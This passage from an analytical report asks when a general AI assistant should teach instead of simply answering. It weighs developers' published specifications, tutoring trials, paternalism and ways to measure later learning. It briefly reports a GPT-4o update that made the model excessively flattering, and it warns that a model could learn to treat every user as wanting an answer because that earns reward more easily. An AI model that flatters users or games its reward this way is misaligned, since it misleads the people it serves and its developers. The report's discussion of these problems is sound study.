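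Of the 88 studies Adak and colleagues audited, 77 (87.5%) assessed teaching quality in some way beyond checking answers, but only 34 (38.6%) measured any later outcome for the learner or the task. Just nine (10.2%) combined an estimate of what the student knew, an action based on that estimate, an explicit teaching policy and a later outcome. Of the 20 studies that estimated what the student knew, 14 used the estimate to choose what the tutor did.

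Adak and colleagues counted doubtful cases as absent, so these figures may be slightly low. But the methods in this section follow the same pattern. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues tested their tutor with models and human raters, and so did Chang and colleagues. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used only models. None of the three groups tested a tutor with real learners. Among the tutors described here, only LearnLM and the Gemini models that incorporated it have been tested in trials that measured what students could do afterwards.

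## When should a general assistant teach instead of simply answering?

Designers of a school's tutoring software can assume that its users are there to learn, but designers of a general assistant can't. The message "solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5" may come from a student with a test next week, her father checking her homework, a technician who needs the number for a job, or a retired man who does algebra for fun. A hint would suit the student and the retired man but waste the technician's time.

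### How many people use assistants to learn

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI staff and outside economists, classified about 10% of ChatGPT messages as requests for tutoring or teaching. This figure probably misses a lot of homework, because a pasted equation or a request for an essay may fall under calculation or writing instead.

In April 2025 Anthropic reported on about 575,000 conversations from accounts with university email addresses. In roughly 47% of them, students sought an answer or a finished piece of work with little back-and-forth. Some wanted answers to multiple-choice questions, but others asked a conceptual question or wanted a study guide, so 47% is not an estimate of copying. Both figures are more than a year old, but they show that learning is a common use of assistants, that most messages are about something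 else, and that it is unclear from a request for a direct answer what the person will do with it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as built around five values. The two most relevant here are faithfulness to human intent and human agency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. When a student asks for the value of x, answering "17" is faithful to her request but does little to strengthen her ability to understand.

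In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." The model may raise something the person might care about on reflection, such as the chance of regretting an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. Applied to homework, this suggests that the model could mention the test and offer a hint, but should give the solution if the student still wants it.

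That reading is an inference from the general rule. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. A homework question with no stated purpose is a hard case.

Anthropic published its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, on 21 January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask the company's model, Claude, to consider both what a person wants from the current exchange and the goals behind it. They accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection," such as when someone wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn to write it. They treat the case differently if the person has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

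The two companies differ slightly on how to treat a student who pastes in an equation and says nothing else. Anthropic's wording gives Claude some room to withhold the answer if there is good evidence that she is studying, while OpenAI puts more weight on what she has decided. But Anthropic also tells Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, so the models might behave alike in practice.

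Both companies say their models don't yet fully behave as the documents describe. Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Spec. Such tests can show whether a model offers a hint when its developer wants one, but not whether the hint helped anyone.

### Answering as asked

The simplest policy is to do what the person asks. This suits the technician, and it can also help learners. In the experiments with undergraduates' essays and with the Berlin textbook, people who could question a chatbot about a new topic learned more than those who couldn't. Beginners may also learn a procedure from a worked example, so a solution with its steps is a better default than a number alone. A hurried reader loses almost nothing by getting the steps too.

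The evidence against direct answers comes mainly from people who practised a method and then had to use it alone, as in the Turkish classrooms and the fraction experiment. It also applies to anyone who will face a similar test, including an apprentice or someone preparing for a job interview. It has little bearing on the technician, who loses nothing by copying the answer if he will never have to solve the equation unaided.

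An assistant can also teach less by doing more than the person asked. In the blog post *AI is antithetical to learning*, the programmer joladev (2026) describes asking a model for the commands that look up a domain's DNS records (the public entries that tell computers where to find a website). The model ran the lookup and returned the records. Giving the commands, as requested, would have been more educational. One anecdote can't show how often assistants do a task when asked how to do it, but this may become more common as they carry out more tasks themselves.

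### Asking about the goal

An assistant could ask, "Are you practising this, or do you just need the answer?" Whether the question is worth its nuisance depends on how likely it is that the person wants to learn. Suppose, with invented values, that a hint saves a learner six minutes of later study but wastes two minutes for anyone who wanted only the answer. The question takes everyone half a minute, and people reply truthfully. If q is the chance that the person wants to learn, the average benefits in minutes, compared with simply answering, are:

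- hint first: 6q − 2(1 − q)
- ask first: 6q − 0.5

| Chance that the person wants to learn (q) | Answer | Hint first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −1.6 | −0.2 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 0 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

With these values, asking is best when q is between about 8% and 75%. Outside that range, the assistant is sure enough of the goal that the question mostly wastes time.

The calculation overstates the benefit of asking people what they want, because they may not know or say, as the German study of ninth-graders found. If half of the learners in the example replied that they only wanted the answer, the benefit of asking at q = 30% would fall from 1.3 minutes to 0.4, no better than giving everyone a hint.

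The assistant could remember the reply and ask less often. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's revised Spec includes guidance on using earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what people intend. But a stored preference could be wrong within days, because goals can change, as they did near a deadline for the computer science students Lin and colleagues interviewed.

### Offering a choice

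An assistant can offer both a hint and the full solution, perhaps as two buttons, instead of asking why someone wants help. Choosing takes the technician only a second. Tutoring research offers some support for this. Students in the Tennessee trial clicked Khanmigo's ready-made prompts more often than they wrote their own questions, and the ASSISTments students learned more when they asked for hints than when hints appeared after every error.

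However, the ASSISTments students were in a lesson, and the software had no button that finished the homework. When older tutors put the answer a few clicks away, students often clicked straight to it. Offering a choice will therefore mostly help people who already want to learn but hadn't thought to ask for a hint. Students who just want to finish can still copy the answer after a slight delay.

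An offer to let her try first should come before the answer, because once the assistant has printed x = 17, she can no longer try without knowing it. If the assistant has already answered, it would do better to offer a new equation to practise on, such as 4(x − 2) = 3x + 7, than to offer hints on the one she has seen solved.

### Inferring the goal from context

Most conversations contain clues about whether the person wants to learn, and an assistant can combine them the way a knowledge-tracing tutor combines right and wrong answers. Suppose that 30% of people who send a school-level equation want to learn, and that they are four times as likely as the others to paste it from a numbered worksheet. If the equation comes from such a worksheet, the odds that the person wants to learn rise from 30:70 to 120:70, a probability of about 63%. These numbers are invented too, and a real assistant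 would have to estimate them from people whose goals it later found out.

At 63%, more than a third of the people would still want only the answer. The father and a teacher writing an answer key use the same worksheet as the student, so the worksheet alone doesn't show who wants to learn. Gaming detectors had the same difficulty telling users' intentions apart, even with records of the lesson, the skill and the student's errors. A general assistant handles thousands of subjects and often has only a single message to go on.

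The type of task may be a more reliable clue than the person's apparent motives. Lin and colleagues also interviewed six university instructors and compared their rules with what the 16 students did. Instructors and students clearly disagreed about having a model write an essay or solve a quiz, but broadly agreed about revising a draft, correcting a quiz already attempted and looking up information. The researchers recommend guardrails by default where the two groups disagreed and short checks of understanding where they agreed. The study is small and covers one subject, and its recommendation concerns students, not people outside a course, such as a shopkeeper who wants a letter written.

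If an assistant holds back an answer, some people will say they are teachers. Askell and colleagues discuss a harder version of this problem, in which a user says she is a nurse and asks about overdoses. They favour believing her unless the context makes the claim implausible. A false claim about homework does far less damage, so the case for believing the supposed teacher is stronger. A determined student can therefore still get the answer, so the assistant should use its guess about who is asking only to choose its first reply, which the person can then correct in a few words.

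Even a correct guess about her goal doesn't show what she knows, or whether she could make use of a hint. Asking to see one line of her working would give a general assistant a better basis for choosing how to help than speculating about who she is.

### Letting schools and parents set the mode

The tutoring evidence applies best when a school chooses how the assistant behaves, because the school knows who the learners are, what they are studying and when the test is. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for this. In OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), an application developer's instructions outrank its users' instructions, and Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 ranking is basically the same. Anthropic likewise lets a business or school that builds on Claude limit what its users can change. So a school can require students to attempt a problem before the assistant gives a solution, and students can't cancel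 that rule by telling the assistant to ignore it.

Institutions already write such instructions. A template from Brigham Young University instructs a teacher's AI assistant to offer drafts and options, leave grading and final judgements to the teacher, and invite the teacher to reject what it produces. The template is meant for teachers, but a school could write a student version in the same way.

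Schools may not use the control they have. At Maryland, only two instructors had the assistant's guiding mode switched on at the end of the term. A school's setting also applies only to the school's own software, and students can open another chatbot on their phones. Lin and colleagues found that some instructors responded to this by grading students' prompts and chat records along with their work. That gives students a reason to use an assistant well wherever they use it, although they can also copy an answer and then fake a thoughtful conversation.

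Parents have a similar claim to decide for a young child, and companies can set defaults by age, as OpenAI does for teenagers. None of the trials in this report tested a mode that parents had chosen. A parent is less likely than a teacher to know whether tonight's worksheet is practice, revision or a graded assignment, so a setting that lets the child see the solution after showing an attempt seems safer than one that always withholds it.

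When an adult hasn't indicated why she is asking, the best default is probably to answer directly and show the steps, then offer practice if the question looks like schoolwork. If she has said she is learning, or a school has set the assistant's mode, the assistant has good reason to ask for an attempt first. The trials support asking for an attempt in those cases better than they support the direct-answer default, but nobody has tested either policy on a general population.

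### Is withholding an answer paternalistic?

Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for their own good. It would be clearly paternalistic, and rude, to refuse to give the technician his number because he would benefit from algebra. OpenAI said it made most of its defaults easy to override partly to avoid paternalism. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can judge what is good for them.

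Another worry is that hundreds of millions of people use the same few assistants, so a company that trained its model to favour learning over convenience would impose one view of a good life on all of them. OpenAI gives a related reason for caution in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. It regards benefiting humanity as its own aim and doesn't want its models to pursue that aim on their own initiative.

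In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, it is right to seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time, and he only risks falling, Mill thought others should warn him and let him choose. An assistant nearly always has time to warn a student. She may not know that copying will leave her worse prepared, since the Turkish students who copied thought they had learned as much as anyone. A warning leaves the choice to her and helps her make it well. If she understands the warning and still wants the answer, refusing her is harder to defend, unless she is a child or a school has set that rule for its own course.

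A student who is refused an answer can easily get it from another chatbot. Defenders of withholding answers sometimes argue that refusal therefore barely restricts her, but this weakens the case for refusing just as much, because she won't learn from a refusal she can get around in seconds.

People sometimes want an assistant to withhold answers. A student may tell it on Sunday to give her only hints until Friday's test, then type "just tell me" on Wednesday night. Giving her the answer would follow her latest request but go against the one she made when she was thinking about the whole week. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Spec, a later message overrides an earlier one from the same person if the two conflict, which favours giving her the answer. A developer could instead offer a setting that she turns on herself and that takes a day to turn off, so that only her own earlier choice would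 hold her back. The people who choose such a setting would probably be fairly motivated already, though, so it would do less for those who copy answers most.

### Does unaided skill still matter?

Most people no longer do long division by hand, and few regret it. If an assistant is always available and nearly always right, the scores this report uses to measure learning may describe a situation that seldom arises outside exams. This objection is serious, and it is correct for some skills. Practising a procedure is a poor use of time if you will always delegate it and it leads to nothing else.

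The strongest reply is that people who rely on an assistant's work have to be able to tell when it is wrong. The software engineers who had used AI fell furthest behind on debugging, the skill needed to check a model's code. In Turkey, students copied answers from a model that was wrong about half the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such problems, which reduces the need for checking but also leaves people who haven't found an error in months with little reason to keep looking.

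This reply supports less teaching than it first seems to, because checking is often easier than solving. A student can put x = 17 into the equation and find that both sides come to 39, using only arithmetic and without knowing how to multiply out a bracket. But she can't tell from substitution whether she had the right equation. If four tickets cost $36 in total after $2 off each, and the assistant writes 4x − 2 = 36 instead of 4(x − 2) = 36, its answer of $9.50 will satisfy its own equation. To catch the mistake, she has to understand what the bracket is for. An assistant that cannot teach everything might therefore prioritize what a problem means and how to test an answer over fluency in the steps between.

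Later learning also depends on earlier learning. A student who has the assistant do her work on brackets this year will need brackets again for quadratic equations, and she will not understand a hint that mentions them. This argument is weaker for adults who have finished their education.

### What if people would rather not learn?

Many people want help so that they can spend their time on something else. Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work (*Public Benefit Report*, 2026). One user in South Korea said, "I just want AI to give me back my time." The report also mentions a lawyer in India who had feared Shakespeare's prose and began to read *Hamlet*. The company selected these examples, but they are a reminder that the same person may want to learn some things and have others done for them.

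An assistant should accept such choices, but people rarely make them. A student decides to copy tonight's exercise, and then tomorrow's, without ever deciding to give up mathematics. The loss can build up, as it did in the Chinese county. An assistant that can see the pattern could point it out once, for instance by telling the student that it has solved her last twenty bracket problems and asking whether she wants to try the next one. If she declines, it should drop the subject.

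Whether an assistant teaches or simply answers sometimes affects other people too. A patient, for example, cares whether a nurse can calculate a dose when the computer is down. But that is a reason for nursing schools to test their students without AI, which they can do far more reliably than an assistant can guess that a user is a nurse.

### Measuring benefit after the conversation

An assistant trained only on immediate ratings cannot learn any of this. The training methods for dedicated tutors use simulated students to estimate later success, but a general assistant serves people with different goals, so no single test score can measure how well it helps them. The right measure for someone who wants to learn is what she can do later without help, while for the technician it is whether the number was right and how long he spent getting it.

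A developer could collect the first measure by experiment. It would randomly assign volunteers who say they are studying something to an assistant that answers directly or one that asks for an attempt first. A week or more later, everyone would take a short test on new problems without AI. The developer would compare the two policies over many conversations, so it wouldn't have to work out what each message had taught.

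A comparison between direct and stricter versions of an assistant must include the people who stop using it. Suppose 55% of people with the direct version pass the test. With the stricter version, 40% of people leave for another chatbot and 30% of them pass, while 75% of those who stay pass. If we count only those who stay, the stricter version seems to add 20 percentage points. Across everyone who started with it, the pass rate is 57% (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 75), a gain of two points. A developer that tested only its remaining users would reward the model for driving weak students away.

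A developer could also collect ratings later, by showing people their test results and then asking which kind of help they would choose next time. This would come close to showing what they endorse on reflection, instead of relying on a model's estimate. Taking the test may not be enough, since most people in the experiment with painters' styles still held their mistaken view afterwards. It would help to show each person how she did on topics she had practised each way. The developer could then train a second model to predict these delayed ratings, and train the assistant on its predictions.

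Developers should score a model's guess about a person's goal separately from its response. Otherwise, if the model can earn reward more easily by satisfying people who want answers, it may come to treat everyone as wanting one. People's later reports of why they asked would be an imperfect check on those guesses.

Satisfaction is a risky substitute for any of these measures. *SpecEval* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discouraged flattery. OpenAI linked the problem to changes meant to make better use of user feedback. Askell and colleagues want people to leave a conversation with Claude "feeling better off." That may be a sensible aim for advice or company, but the Harvard physics students felt they had learned more from the lectures when they had actually learned less.

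Engagement is also hard to interpret. A student may send thirty messages because she is absorbed or because she is lost. Once she learns to multiply out brackets, she will stop asking about them, and a developer that rewards return visits will count her success as a loss. joladev complains that models end nearly every reply by offering to do something else, which keeps users coming back and distances them from the work. Fewer requests for help with a skill are a good sign if the learner can also do it alone, but she needs to be tested without the assistant to check that she hasn't just given up.
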